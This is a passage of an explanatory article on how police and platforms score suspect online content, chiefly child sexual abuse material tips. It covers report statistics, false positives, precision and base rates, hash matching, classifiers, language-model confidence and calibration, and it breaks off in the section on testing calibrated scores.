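# Risk-probability scores for suspect online content in police work: calibration, communication and over-reliance

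## Why police score online content, and what a score can mean

A risk-probability score for online content is a number that software assigns to an image, chat, post or platform report to express how likely it is to show a given offence or danger. Police units use such scores, or cruder versions of them, because they receive far more suspect material than their officers can open. Scoring is one way to triage this material, which means deciding what to examine first, what can wait and what to leave unexamined.

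The score applies to an item, meaning one piece of content or one report, and not to the person behind it. Some people receive illegal pictures they never asked for, and an offender's phone can hold mostly harmless ones.

Much of the published data on this work concerns child sexual abuse material (CSAM), so the route of a CSAM tip is a good example of where scores are used.

### From the platform to the investigator

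Tips usually come from companies. US federal law requires an online platform that learns of apparent child sexual exploitation on its service to report it to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a private American nonprofit, has run since 1998. Shehan (2026), in *Testimony of Staca Shehan*, told a US Senate subcommittee on behalf of NCMEC that platforms must report what they actually know about, but that the law does not require them to search for exploitation or to make their reports timely, substantive or consistent. The tips that reach police therefore depend heavily on which detection tools each company chooses to run and how it configures them.

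The two relevant kinds of tool are hash matching and classifiers. Hash-matching software computes a short code from each file and compares it with a list of codes for files that analysts have already confirmed as illegal. A classifier is a model that has learned from examples and gives a numerical score to material nobody has reviewed before. Its output is the first score that can enter the process. The company picks a threshold, the score above which it takes a stated action, and reports material that scores above it. The report does not have to include the score.

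NCMEC, the clearing house, received 21.3 million reports in 2025, containing 61.8 million images, videos and other files, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Members of the public sent about 170,000 of the reports and companies sent the rest. Five companies sent more than three quarters of the total, so a single changed setting at one of them can alter the overall flow of reports.

NCMEC's analysts label files with the type of content, the apparent age range of the children, and details such as violence or the presence of infants. They labelled more than 14.6 million files in 2025, and hash matching then recognises the same files when they come in again. This happens often, as only 7.3 million of the 26.3 million reported videos were unique. Through notices from companies, internal alerts and manual review, NCMEC picked out more than 53,000 reports, about one in 400, as urgent or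 as involving a child in imminent danger. The need to find these reports early is probably the best argument for scoring content.

NCMEC also sorts reports by how much police can do with them. A "referral" is a report in which the company has given enough information for law enforcement to act on, usually user details, imagery and a possible location. An "informational" report either lacks that information or concerns viral imagery that many people have already reported. NCMEC counted more than 18.8 million referrals and more than 4.5 million informational reports for 2025. Together they total 23.3 million, two million more than the year's intake, so neither figure can be treated as a share of that intake.

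About 77% of the 2025 reports concerned users outside the United States, and these go to police in some 170 countries and territories. Reports on users in the United States go mostly to the Internet Crimes Against Children (ICAC) task forces, police units that specialise in these offences.

Staff at Germany's federal criminal police office, the BKA, check whether the content in each tip is criminal under German law, work out which local force has jurisdiction, and pass the tip on. The number of tips rose from 55,635 in 2020 to 180,287 in 2023. In 2024 it reached 205,728, of which 106,353 were relevant under German criminal law, according to the Bundesministerium des Innern's *Sexueller Missbrauch von Kindern* (2025), a joint release by the interior ministry and the BKA. In 2023, 89,336 tips were relevant, according to a paper of the German parliament, the Bundestag (2025). So roughly half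 the tips in each of those two years were not relevant under German criminal law, and the share barely changed as the volume rose.

BKA president Holger Münch said at a press conference that the BKA had forwarded cases to the state authorities 16,000 times in 2024, according to heise online's *Sexual abuse*. Because one forwarded case may combine several tips, treating 205,728, 106,353 and 16,000 as successive stages and calculating a success rate from them would be a guess at best.

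In the BKA's *Keine Entwarnung* (2026), Münch spoke of more than 100,000 criminally relevant tips for 2025. He also warned that a gap in the EU's rules has hampered the detection and reporting of this material since early April 2026. A drop in German tips in 2026 may therefore have nothing to do with how much abuse takes place.

Reports finally reach a local investigator. NCMEC supplies forces with a case management tool in which they can tailor their own queue of reports, and a score can also be used here to order the queue. By this point an item has passed a company's threshold, NCMEC's review and perhaps a national office's legal check. Because the remaining items are so heavily selected, a detector that worked well on a platform's raw uploads may not work as well on them.

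### False tips and useless tips

In April 2026 Chuck Grassley, who chairs the US Senate's Judiciary Committee, opened an inquiry into eight technology companies over the quality of their reports. The eight had sent more than 17 million reports in 2025, 81% of the total. The most extreme case was Amazon AI Services, the account Amazon uses to report material it finds while collecting training data for its AI models. It sent 1.1 million reports. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) cites NCMEC's conclusion that police could act on none of them, because none identified a suspect or a place.

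Two weeks later, nearly all of them also turned out to be wrong. In a letter to Grassley, Amazon (2026) explained that it scans public web data for known CSAM before training on it, and that the scan produced 1,098,047 detections in 2025, which the company removed and reported. When people at Amazon then reviewed the detections, they confirmed 4,376. Amazon retracted the other 99.6% as false positives. It did not explain why a scan for known material had produced so many.

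The retraction also shows how much one loose setting can distort public statistics. NCMEC's total of 21.3 million reports for 2025 includes Amazon's million, so about 5% of the total consists of harmless files from a single account. In March 2026 NCMEC told Grassley that 1.5 million of the 2025 reports had some connection to generative AI, but the figure in its annual report is "more than 400,000", and the difference is about the size of Amazon's batch.

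The dispute over Meta is less one-sided. Meta sent nearly 11 million reports in 2025, and NCMEC found quality problems in nearly 1.2 million reports about online enticement or child sex trafficking. The Washington Times (2026), citing NCMEC's letter, reported that police closed 28% of Facebook reports and 36% of Instagram reports because the reports lacked the information needed to open an investigation. NCMEC also complained of false positives from a classifier that Meta uses to find users who lie about their age.

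Meta (2026) disputed this picture in its reply to Grassley, but it also described a problem with reports based on its age classifier. The classifier estimates a user's age from profile details, account activity and interactions, and Meta reports a conversation if the classifier indicates that the user is a child, even if the user claims to be an adult. Police told the company that its reports did not adequately explain why it believed the user was a minor, which left them without grounds to obtain a subpoena or a search warrant. Meta had turned a probabilistic estimate into an unexplained assertion. It rewrote the wording of its reports in March 2025, added profile texts and longer stretches of conversation, and in December 2025 introduced a tag for reports where the classifier is the only sign that the user is a child.

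Meta also partly blamed NCMEC. In September 2025 the two had agreed on a new category for sexualised chats without aggravating factors, which NCMEC was to treat as informational. According to Meta, a coding error at NCMEC sent these reports straight to the ICAC task forces until January 2026, and fixing it cut the non-CSAM reports reaching the task forces by about 45%. If Meta's account of NCMEC's mistake is right, a good part of what investigators experienced as bad detection was a routing error that a better classifier would not have fixed.

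These complaints combine two problems that need different remedies. Some tips are false because the content does not show the offence, while others are useless because the content shows the offence but nobody can tell where it happened or who committed it. X.AI's 2025 reports had the second problem. Police could at first act on fewer than 10% of them, and the company fixed this by resending them all with fuller user details. TikTok's problem was closer to the first, since it routinely reported content that had nothing to do with child exploitation. A score for how likely an item is to show an offence can help with false tips but not with useless ones, so a unit that filters by this score alone will still spend its time on clear offences that it cannot pursue.

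By August 2026, NCMEC had written that all eight companies had significantly improved, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). Amazon now has people confirm its public-web detections before it reports them. The release lists fixes of this kind but gives no new error rates, and it comes from the office claiming credit for the changes, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

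### The tools police have

Police also run probabilistic tools of their own. The fullest public list for England and Wales comes from PROBabLE Futures, a British research project on such systems in law enforcement. In *Mapping the Probabilistic AI Ecosystem in Criminal Justice in England and Wales*, Taka, Sevegnani and colleagues (2025) found 58 tools that learn from data and sorted them by what they do with their input. Analysis tools classify, match or transcribe content, such as by detecting a weapon in a picture. Synthesis tools combine data to make a prediction or a profile, such as a person's probability of reoffending. Generation tools write new text, such as a summary of a witness statement. Of these tools, 64% analyse, 33% synthesise and 26% generate, which adds up to more than 100% because some do more than one.

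The tools are mostly meant for the early stages of a case. Of the 58, 43 can be used in investigation and 37 in intelligence work, but only two at the charging decision and one at trial. A third of the tools are in regular use, and a slightly larger group has only reached the pilot stage. Outside companies built 57% of the tools, so a force will often rely on a score whose workings belong to another organisation. The list is certainly incomplete, since Taka and colleagues relied on public sources and 16 interviewees, including nine officers from seven forces.

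A content score belongs with the analysis tools, but other kinds of tools may also use it. In one chain that the mapping describes, one piece of software extracts hate-speech topics from text and another uses them to build offender profiles. A doubtful reading of a post then contributes to a judgement about a person.

### An invented unit

The basic measures of such a tool are easiest to learn with round numbers. A hypothetical police unit receives 10,000 items a month, and its software gives each one a score and flags those above a threshold. Of these items, 500 are true cases, meaning that full human review finds that they meet the stated definition of the offence or danger. The other 9,500 are harmless in the sense that they do not meet that definition, so its wording greatly affects which items count as true cases.

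| Invented unit, one month | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Harmless items | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| Total | 925 | 9,075 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of incoming items that are true cases, here 500 out of 10,000, or 5%. Recall is the share of true cases that the software flags, 450 out of 500, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, 475 out of 9,500, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are true cases, 450 out of 925, or 49%.

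People who meet these figures for the first time tend to find the last one surprising. The software catches nine true cases in ten and wrongly flags only one harmless item in twenty, and still about half of its flags are wrong. The reason is that harmless items outnumber true cases nineteen to one, so a small slice of the harmless pile is as large as nearly the whole of the other. With *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false-positive rate,

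precision = (*r* × *b*) / (*r* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

which for the invented unit is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.0475), or 0.49.

Recall and the false-positive rate describe how the software treats each kind of item. Precision depends on both rates and on how common each kind is. Suppose software with the same 90% recall and 5% false-positive rate screened reports of which one in 400 was urgent, about the share that NCMEC escalated in 2025. Of 10,000 reports, 25 would be urgent. The software would flag 22 or 23 of them, along with about 499 that were not urgent, so precision would drop to 4%.

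Amazon's scan had a precision of 0.4%, but it could still have been unlikely to flag any given harmless file. Amazon did not say how many files it scanned. If it scanned a billion, a number chosen only for illustration, the false-positive rate was about 0.1%, one-fiftieth of the invented unit's. Even at that rate, the scan would have wrongly flagged about a million files, because so many of the files were harmless.

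Overall accuracy, the share of all items that the software gets right, is a poor guide in these conditions. The invented unit's software gets 9,475 of 10,000 items right, or just under 95%. Software that never flagged anything would get 9,500 right, a slightly higher score, without finding anyone.

Whether 49% is good enough depends on what the unit does with a flag. It is excellent for choosing what officers read, since they open 925 items and find 450 true cases, compared with about 46 if the items were drawn at random. It would be alarming as grounds for searching a home, because roughly every second flag is a mistake. Another 50 true cases remain among the unflagged items, which nobody has opened, or about one in every 180. Lowering the threshold would catch some of them but also produce more false flags.

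### A rank, a severity grade and a probability

All of this involves comparing the score with a threshold. But "risk score" can refer to three different quantities, and a reader can't tell from the number alone which one it is.

A rank only puts items in order. An item scored 0.8 goes ahead of one scored 0.4, but this does not mean that it is twice as likely to be a true case, or even that it is likely to be one. Of the 200 highest-ranked items in the invented unit, 150 might be true cases in one month and 20 in another, with the ranking in perfect order both times.

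A severity grade expresses how bad the content would be if it were real. NCMEC's labels for violence or for infants in an image can inform such a grade, but they don't help determine whether a doubtful image is what it seems to be. The steps between grades are also rarely equal, so two grade 2 items are not necessarily equivalent to one grade 4 item.

A probability is a claim about frequency, so anyone can check it against outcomes. If the software gives 200 items a probability of 30%, about 60 of them should prove to be true cases. A score that passes this check is a calibrated probability. Checking it properly takes some work, but a unit can then add up the probabilities in a queue to estimate how many true cases it contains, and from that how many officers it needs. It can also compare this month's queue with last month's. Until someone has compared a model's raw score with outcomes, it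 is safer to treat it as a rank, even though it often looks like a probability because it lies between 0 and 1.

The three can rank the same items differently. Suppose the invented unit receives a picture that has circulated for years, is almost certainly illegal and has been traced by police before. On the same morning it receives a chat that has a 20% probability of showing an adult arranging to meet a child. The picture ranks first by probability but second by severity. A ranked list would not show which consideration decided the order.

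Real tips are already ambiguous in this way. The dating service Grindr marked some of its 2025 reports "high priority", which may have meant that an offence was likely, grave or recent. An officer could not tell which. The Washington Times reported that 93% of these reports lacked any location, so in most cases an officer would not have known where to go even if the tag had been clear.

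## Defining the event and producing a raw score

A probability has to refer to a specific event, and Grindr's "high priority" tag didn't specify one. Anyone who builds or buys a scoring tool should be able to define the event in one sentence that covers what has to be true, who decides whether it is, and by what date. For example, the event could be "a trained reviewer in this unit will find, within 30 days, that the image meets the legal definition of CSAM". An officer can check a score of 85% against that definition, but can't check "85% risk" alone because it could refer to any event.

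### Four events

Police who deal with online content care about at least four events: the item is illegal, a child or another person is in danger now, the account holder has committed an offence, and police are able to act. Their ability to act depends on whether they have a name, a place, jurisdiction and free officers. The table gives invented probabilities for three invented items.

| Invented item | Item is illegal | Someone is in present danger | Account holder committed an offence | Police can act |
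|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old abuse picture that a user received in a large group chat | 98% | 1% | 15% | 60% |
| Chat in which an adult arranges to meet a child, with only a username | 70% | 60% | 65% | 10% |
| Post by a man who writes that he will kill himself tonight | 1% | 50% | 1% | 80% |

The picture comes first if the unit ranks by illegality, the chat comes first if it ranks by danger or by the account holder's guilt, and the suicide post comes first if it ranks by whether police can act. Each order is legitimate for some purpose. A vendor who combines the four columns into one "risk score" has chosen among these orders for the buyer.

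An officer also cannot get a combined figure by multiplying the figures across a row. The recipient can only have committed an offence by holding the picture if it is illegal, so the 15% already allows for the chance that it is legal. Multiplying the 15% by 98% would count that chance twice.

Whether police act also depends on how busy they are. Denmark received 7,556 reports of online child sexual abuse in 2022 and opened 2,474 cases. In 2024 it received 10,918 reports and opened 2,097 cases, so the ratio fell from about 33 cases per 100 reports to 19. The ratio is rough because one case can cover several reports, but a score fitted to Danish police action in 2022 would probably have been much too high two years later, even if the content of the reports had stayed the same.

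The Australian Federal Police has a triage tool built around this kind of event. Mount, Mazerolle and colleagues (2021), in *Triaging online child abuse material*, first examined the checklist the force was using for CyberTipline tips. Only six of its questions had a statistically significant association with officers achieving a "police action". The researchers judged the checklist unfit for triage and used their findings to design a replacement that is quicker to complete. They found that the relevant factors were an immediate threat to a child, how solvable the case looked, what the images and chat showed, and criticality, with some weight given to professional judgement.

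Choosing factors this way makes sense because a tip that leads nowhere rarely helps a child, but it ties the tool to what police did in the past. If officers had seldom acted on tips about abuse livestreamed from abroad because those cases were hard to solve, signs of livestreaming would be only weakly associated with police action and could drop out of the tool, however grave the abuse. A separate question about immediate threat partly guards against this.

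Mount and colleagues tried the new tool on a random sample of tips from 2018 and reported a 93.6% convergence between its risk ratings and the old tool's. This figure measures agreement with a checklist that the same researchers had just found unfit, not accuracy. Suppose both tools simply rate tips high or low, and the old one is right about 800 tips in 1,000. A new tool that agrees with it on 936 could be right about as many as 864 or as few as 736, depending on which tool was right in the 64 disagreements. High agreement is also easy to reach when most tips get the same rating. Two tools that each rated a random 95% of tips as low would agree on about 90% of all tips. The figure does support the claim that officers can reach nearly the same ratings as before with less work.

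### A flag that was correct and wrong

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen genitals to keep track of the problem, and a nurse asked the family to send pictures before a video appointment. His phone copied the photographs to Google's servers, where the company's classifier for previously unseen abuse images flagged them. According to The New York Times' *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022), a human moderator would then have checked the flag before Google reported the father to the CyberTipline. Police obtained warrants for everything in his account, including his searches, messages and location history. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred. A father in Houston went through nearly the same thing a day later.

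EFF, an American digital rights group, blamed a "mistaken AI". The Times reporter, who had seen Mark's pictures, found the decision to flag them understandable because they were explicit photographs of a child's genitals. Both views are defensible because they concern different events. If the classifier's task was to find explicit images of children, it was right. If its task was to find illegal images, it was wrong, and so was the moderator. Carissa Byrne Hessick, a law professor who writes about these offences, told the newspaper that medical images do not qualify. Whether the account holder had committed an offence is a separate question, and the police concluded that he had not.

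A more accurate image classifier might not have helped, because the evidence of innocence was not in the photographs. Google's head of child safety operations said that reviewers had seen no rash or redness in them. The Houston father cleared himself by showing a detective his messages with the paediatrician. Software that receives only the image cannot take such messages into account, which limits how well any image score can predict guilt. Google stood by its decisions in both cases and did not restore the accounts.

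### Where the labels come from

Developers train and test software on items that somebody has labelled with an outcome. NCMEC counted the sons of both fathers among more than 4,260 potential new child victims it reported to authorities in 2021. If a developer had used those reports as training labels without the later police findings, the developer would have labelled the medical photographs as true cases.

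Reviewers often disagree even when they see the same material and follow the same rules. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) assembled 4,000 test items, some of them prompts that people had sent to chatbots and the rest prompts paired with the replies. A language model proposed a category and a severity tier for each item, from benign to extreme, and trained annotators then checked and corrected its labels. The model and the humans agreed on 69.9% of the prompts and 63.2% of the prompt-and-reply pairs, even though the humans had started from the model's suggestions. These items are milder than much of what police handle, and the criteria are different, so the rates do not carry over to police work. Still, the results suggest that a force should measure how often its own reviewers agree before it treats their decisions as the truth.

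When true cases are rare, even a low error rate in review can badly distort the training data. If the invented unit's reviewers examined all 10,000 items and misjudged 2% of the true cases and 2% of the harmless items, they would confirm 490 of the 500 true cases but also mark 190 harmless items as true. More than a quarter of the items labelled true in the resulting training data would be harmless.

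Laws also differ between countries. Many of the tips that reach the BKA are not relevant under German criminal law, and Sweden also receives reports that describe no crime under Swedish law. A classifier trained on American reviewers' decisions predicts what American reviewers would decide, so a force elsewhere needs its own labels, at least for the kinds of content that the laws treat differently.

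The hardest problem to notice is selective labels, where outcomes exist only for the items somebody chose to investigate. In the invented unit, officers open only the flagged items, so the 50 true cases among the rest have no label. If the unit retrains its software on the opened items alone, 49% of the training items will be true cases, compared with 5% of the real intake. If it adds the unopened items and labels them all harmless, it mislabels the 50 true cases. If most of those 50 are chats in a language the software handles badly, the next version will learn that chats in this language are safe. Its measured performance could even improve, because the missed cases would count as correct rejections.

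Outcomes can stay missing for years. In 2023, Swedish police ran a national operation to deal with unprioritised NCMEC reports going back as far as 2018, and the number of police reports that year was considerably higher than in 2022 or 2024. A model trained in 2022 could not have learned from whatever the operation found. A unit can avoid waiting for such an operation by having officers open a random sample of unflagged items.

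### Hash matching

Tools produce a raw score for an item in several ways. Hash matching has the simplest output, a match or no match. A cryptographic hash such as MD5 finds only exact copies, because changing a single pixel produces a completely different code. A perceptual hash such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA gives similar codes to pictures that look alike, so it can recognise resized or cropped copies. The software measures the distance between two codes and reports a match if it is small enough.

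A match means that the file is identical or very similar to one on a list. Whoever compiled the list judged the content, so if an entry is wrong, every match with it is wrong too. A match does not show whether the child is still in danger or how the file reached the account. It can also be legally unclear whether police need a warrant to open a matched file that nobody at the company has viewed.

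An estimate based on testing puts PhotoDNA's false-positive rate at no more than one in 50 billion. Companies have reported far higher error rates under the EU's temporary rules on scanning, but each company calculated its rate differently.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | What the company counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, hash matching only | 18 of 1,576 (1.14%) | 10 of 1,834 (0.54%) | Flagged items that human reviewers did not confirm, as a share of flagged items |
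| Meta | 11,600 of 3.6 million (0.32%) | 1,800 of 1.5 million (0.12%) | Items restored and account actions reversed, as a share of items acted on |
| LinkedIn | 0 of 0 (0%) | 0 of 0 (0%) | Account actions reversed, as a share of appeals |
| Yubo, new material and grooming | 20% | 13% | Cases flagged as grooming in which moderators took no action |

Google's figures are the closest to precision, which would be 99.46% for 2024. PhotoDNA's one in 50 billion is a false-positive rate, which has a different denominator, so both figures could be true of the same software. The fall from 18 errors to 10 is small enough to be chance.

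Meta counts a detection as an error only if the user gets the decision reversed, so when an innocent person gives up or loses an appeal, the detection counts as correct. Google's method would also have counted the detection of Mark's photographs as correct, because the moderator apparently confirmed them. LinkedIn reported an error rate of 0%, which it calculated by dividing zero by zero. Microsoft reported no rate because it judged its data insufficient. None of these figures measures recall, so they cannot show how much illegal material the tools missed.

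### Image and video classifiers

An image classifier takes the pixels of a file and passes them through a network whose internal weights have been tuned on labelled examples. The network ends with a number for each class, and a standard formula converts these into a score between 0 and 1. With *z*₁ for the class "abuse" and *z*₀ for "everything else",

score = exp(*z*₁) / (exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₀))

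If *z*₁ is 2 and *z*₀ is 0, the score is 0.88. The formula gives a number between 0 and 1 even if the network has learned nothing useful. Developers also tend to train classifiers on data with a much higher share of true cases than a police queue contains, which pushes scores up until somebody corrects them against outcomes.

Scoring a video also requires choosing how to combine the scores of its frames. A common method is to keep the highest score, which catches a short scene in a long recording but creates more chances for a false flag. If each harmless frame had a one in 1,000 chance of a false flag, and frames were independent, a harmless video of 1,000 frames would have a 63% chance of at least one false flag. The real figure would be lower because neighbouring frames look alike, but a classifier's error rate on single pictures still can't be used as its error rate on videos.

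Thorn, an American nonprofit that makes detection tools, has advertised a setting for its classifier with 99% precision. People quote this figure alongside a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but if recall is 90%, the two are consistent only at a base rate of about 10%, meaning that one file in ten is a true case. On a platform where one file in 10,000 is a true case, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 8%. To interpret a precision figure, a buyer therefore needs to know what mixture of files produced it.

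### Text classifiers

A grooming classifier rates a conversation on a series of characteristics and combines the ratings into an overall score. The characteristics might include a question about the child's age or a request to move to another app. Some tools also use metadata, such as how the two accounts came into contact. The developer has to decide how much of the conversation the software analyses at once, because a message that looks innocent alone can be alarming after two weeks of flattery.

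Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers, reported 87% "accuracy" for its grooming detection. This is again precision, since moderators confirmed 87 of every 100 flagged conversations. The company's 13% error rate counts the flagged cases in which moderators took no action, though they may have had reasons other than the chat being harmless.

The main difficulty with threats and extremism is defining them. The same words can be a plan, a joke, a quotation or a warning to others, and a detector that searches for phrases will flag them all. Ding and colleagues tested how much the definition matters by drawing the line between safe and unsafe at different points on their severity scale. They treated everything above benign as unsafe under a strict rule, and only the top two tiers as unsafe under a loose one. They then measured existing moderation models on the same texts under each rule, using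 F1, which combines precision and recall, and adjusted the thresholds of the openly available models to suit the rule. Even so, Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts was 19.2% lower under the loose rule than under the strict one. A force that adopts a platform's classifier for hateful or violent posts may see a similar drop if its legal threshold is higher than the platform's.

### Weighted checklists

A checklist turns answers about a case into points, multiplies them by weights and adds them up. The weights can come from data or from a person's judgement. *CaseLinker* (Ramachandran, 2026) describes an open-source system of this kind for online child exploitation cases. It searches written case summaries for set words and phrases, and combines six factors into a priority score. The table applies its weights to an invented case, assuming that each factor runs from 0 to 1.

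| Factor | Weight | Value in the invented case | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity indicators | 35% | 1 | 0.35 |
| Victim count | 30% | 0 (not stated) | 0 |
| Case type | 25% | 1 | 0.25 |
| Severity phrases | 15% | 0 | 0 |
| Evidence volume | 10% | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Registered offender | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 125% | | 0.65 |

The weights add up to 125%, so the 35% for severity is really 28% of the total. This does no harm to the final score, because the next step cancels any common factor. CaseLinker rescales the sum so that the lowest case in the batch gets 5 and the highest gets 10:

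score = 5 + 5 × (raw − min) / (max − min)

If the raw sums in the batch run from 0.10 to 0.90, the invented case scores 5 + 5 × 0.55 / 0.80, or 8.4, which CaseLinker classes as high priority. If somebody adds a graver case with a raw sum of 1.20 the next day, the invented case scores 5 + 5 × 0.55 / 1.10, or 7.5, and drops to medium priority even though nothing about it has changed.

The score ranks cases by the author's idea of severity, relative to the rest of the batch, so it is not a probability. If a case has an 84% chance of involving a child in danger, the arrival of a different case does not reduce that chance. The formula also gives at least one case a 10 in every batch, even if all the reports are false, and it does not use case outcomes.

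Missing information also affects the ranking. Victim count carries the second-largest weight, but the software could extract it from only four of the 47 case summaries in Ramachandran's test, because public reports often omit it. If a missing count scores zero, a case with five unmentioned victims ranks below an otherwise identical case with two mentioned ones. When the text does not specify the relationship between offender and victim, the system records it as "stranger". The paper reports a strong predominance of strangers, at 38 of the 47 cases, but readers cannot tell how many of those the default produced.

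The word searches also make mistakes. In the code printed in the paper, the word "baby" anywhere in the text sets the indicator for an infant victim, and because the search matches parts of words, "babysitter" would set it too. The same code searches for "age [5-9]" as a literal string, so it would miss "age 7". These mistakes are easy to find and fix because an officer can trace every point back to a phrase, which is the real advantage of a checklist over a neural network.

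The 47 cases came from the published annual reports of Arizona's ICAC task force for 2011 to 2014. Police had already investigated these cases, so we cannot tell from them how the system would sort raw tips. A manual review found that the top five all involved infants, several victims or severe abuse. This is encouraging, but there was no comparable check for grave cases ranked near the bottom.

### Asking a language model for a number

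The quickest way to get a raw score is now to ask a language model how likely it is, from 0 to 100, that a chat shows grooming. The model writes the number the same way it writes any other text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that a model learns from its training text how people talk when they are sure, which is different from learning how often such people are right.

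Such numbers can still be informative, but how informative varies greatly between models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, asking for an answer and the probability that it was right. It graded the results by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better, and someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% gets 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best with 0.103, close to the one human volunteer's 0.105. Five models did worse than the guesser. The worst, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, recent model from the same family as one of the two best, so a vendor's assurance that its product "uses Gemini" would be little help to a police buyer.

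*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a strong positive relationship between confidence and accuracy overall, but finds that overconfidence grows as tasks get harder. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), models were 16% to 29% accurate on ten-option exam questions that were plainly too difficult for them, and their stated confidence was on average 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. The stated confidence of small models may carry almost no information. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models of 3 to 9 billion parameters that state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. This matters to police because a force that is not allowed to send evidence to an outside company will probably look first at models small enough to run on its own machines.

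The reliability of confident wording also varies by language. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) measured how often models' confidently worded answers were wrong. For GPT-4o, now an old model, 11% of these answers were wrong in English and 18% in Mandarin. A unit that screens chats in several languages should not expect "very likely" to mean the same in each.

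Models also tend to give round numbers. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, 91.4% of the figures from chat models without a separate reasoning stage were multiples of 5%, compared with 61.1% for reasoning models. If the invented unit's 10,000 items all received one of the 21 multiples of 5% from 0 to 100%, an average of 476 items would share each score, and the unit would need another way to order them.

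Another option is to use the probability the model computes internally for the word "yes" or "no", with the same formula as for image classifiers, instead of the confidence it states. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, this probability was closer to the truth than the stated one for every model. But *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites 2023 work in which stated confidence could be better calibrated. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models contain a well-calibrated internal signal of whether the answer is right, which is almost unrelated to the signal behind the stated confidence. Steering the second signal to match the first improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. But this requires access to the model's internals, which commercial suppliers seldom give.

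None of these tests used police material. Most used questions with a single right answer. Whether a chat amounts to grooming is often less clear-cut, so expecting better results on that question would be optimistic.

Developers can also train a language model specifically to give scores, as Ding and colleagues did with FlexGuard. FlexGuard outputs a "calibrated" risk score from 0 to 100, but the score measures severity, and "calibrated" does not have its usual meaning of matching observed frequencies. To make the training data, the researchers had a language model score each text against written criteria. They then compressed each score into one range if the text's existing label was "safe" and another if it was "unsafe". If the ranges were 0 to 50 and 50 to 100, for example, a score of 30 would become 15 for a safe text and 65 for an unsafe one. This removes contradictions between scores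 and labels, but a score of 65 still does not mean that 65 out of 100 such texts are unsafe. An officer who sees "calibrated risk score: 65" on a screen cannot reasonably be expected to know this.

### From the item to the person

Fivecast Onyx, an Australian product that analyses social media, starts from content but also scores people. Information Age, an Australian technology news outlet, obtained a case study that Fivecast shows to prospective customers. In it, Onyx searches posts from July and August 2021 for unrest and anger about the handling of COVID. Detectors look for words, phrases and images in categories such as "bomb threat" and "extremists", and a preset folder contains "protest group terms".

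Risk levels in Onyx also depend on associations with known persons of interest, on online forums, and on links between entities the system labels "risky". The software uses these links to predict "key instigators". In the case study, it connected one Telegram user with a "mate" who was filmed stealing a COVID testing station's sign. It also compared him with known persons of interest living in Badgerys Creek, which the group had mentioned.

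Associations can be evidence. If an account regularly exchanges files with convicted offenders, this reasonably raises the probability that its holder has committed an offence, but it has much less bearing on whether a particular post is a threat. If two people publish the same sentence and only one of them knows a person of interest, a score for the wording should be the same for both, while an Onyx-style risk level can differ. An officer who takes the higher number as a judgement on the post is misled about what the person wrote.

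The software can also pass risk from one person to another through their links. Suppose police have listed A. The software raises B's risk level because B uses A's forum, then raises C's because C is linked to B, who now counts as risky, although neither B nor C has posted anything new. A may be on the list only because police once chose to look at A and not at somebody else, so the selective labels of old investigations would affect the scores of people nobody has investigated. Information Age does not report Onyx's weights or how far it passes risk along, so an outsider cannot tell how strong this effect is. Reuben Kirkham, a computer scientist, told the outlet that opponents of a protest could also create social media traffic to provoke a harsher police response.

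The New South Wales police minister has confirmed that the state's police use Fivecast software for intelligence, but declined to give details. The force did not dispute that the case study was authentic, and said it "does not use any AI enabled tools to predict crime". Even so, an officer who receives the name of a "key instigator" needs to know what that person is supposed to have done and which posts, if any, are evidence of it.

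## Calibrating the score and testing the result

Whatever method produced a raw score, it becomes a probability only after somebody has compared it with outcomes and corrected it. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, a statistics textbook, call a score *f* perfectly calibrated if

P(*Y* = 1 | *f*(*X*)) = *f*(*X*)

Here *X* is the item, and *Y* is 1 for a true case and 0 for a harmless item. The vertical bar means the claim applies only to items with the same score.

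To calibrate a score, a unit sets aside reviewed items that were not used to train the model, compares their scores with the outcomes, and fits a correction. It then tests the corrected score on further unused items, preferably later ones. The model does not change, so a force can calibrate a tool it has bought even if the tool's workings are secret, as long as the tool shows its score.

### Choosing the items

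The items should be a random sample of what reaches the unit, including items that the software did not flag. A correction fitted to a vendor's test collection or another country's reports may be wrong for the unit's own queue.

The same pictures and videos arrive repeatedly. If one copy of a video is used to fit the correction and another to test it, the correction is partly being tested on data it was fitted to. All copies of a file, and ideally all items from one case, should therefore go together in either the fitting set or the test set.

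Reviewers should decide without seeing the score, since otherwise the software influences the outcomes that the unit uses to judge it. In a road-safety study that took this precaution, *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, Rafe and Das (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that answers fixed questions with a probability, on crash reports written by Texas police. For 400 reports, three trained coders answered the same questions as the model, such as whether the driver had been tired or had used a phone. They saw neither the model's probabilities nor each other's answers.

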